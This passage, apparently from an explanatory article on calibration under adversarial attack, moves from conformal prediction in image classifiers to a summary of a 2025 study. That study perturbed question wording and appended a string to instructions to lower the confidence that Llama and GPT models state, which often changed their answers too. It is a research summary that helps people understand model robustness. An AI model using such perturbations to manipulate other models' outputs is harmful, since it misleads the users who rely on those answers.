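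For unequal budgets, the theory is only an approximation for small perturbations. It also predicts that a larger calibration budget shifts the range of tolerable attacks without widening it, but the range widened in the experiments. All the attacks were single-step, so PGD, which takes many steps, might push the share below 88%. The guarantee also doesn't limit confidence in errors, because a network that is often confidently wrong can still meet the 90% target by listing many labels. Overconfidence under attack therefore appears as longer lists, which would help explain why adversarial training, which lowers confidence in errors, also shortened the lists.

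### Confidence that a language model states in words

A language model can also state its confidence in its answer, for example by writing "B, 80%". The model generates this number as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it may not match the probabilities that softmax computes from the model's logits for each possible next token. Users can obtain a stated confidence even from companies that keep those probabilities private.

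The two kinds of confidence also behave differently under attack. In an image classifier, lowering the probability of the predicted class far enough changes the label. A language model's answer and stated confidence can change independently, so an attack can lower the confidence to 10% without changing the answer, or change the answer and leave the confidence at 90%.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on general-knowledge, medical and reasoning questions. Adversarial texts from an existing benchmark, designed to reduce accuracy, lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. Attacks designed to reduce confidence had a larger effect. They made small changes to the wording, such as synonyms and typing errors, and kept those that lowered the stated confidence. They succeeded on under 5% to about 85% of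 questions, depending on the attack, the model and how it had to report its confidence. When they succeeded, confidence fell by about 20 percentage points on average. Adding a short string of words to the model's general instructions caused the largest drop in average confidence over a whole set of questions, about 30 points.

The answers often changed as well, although the attacks weren't designed to change them. With random synonyms, swaps and deletions, 42% of the originally correct answers changed on average, and in some settings all of them did. Some may have changed because the attack altered the question's meaning, for example by deleting a word. Two of these attacks also affected the larger models GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, lowering average confidence by 4 to 7 points and changing 13% to 27% of the correct answers. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or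 made matters worse.

These attacks all lower stated confidence, which shows that it is fragile. They don't test whether an attacker could make a language model state near certainty in a wrong answer, the closest equivalent of the panda labelled as a gibbon. The models tested are several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.
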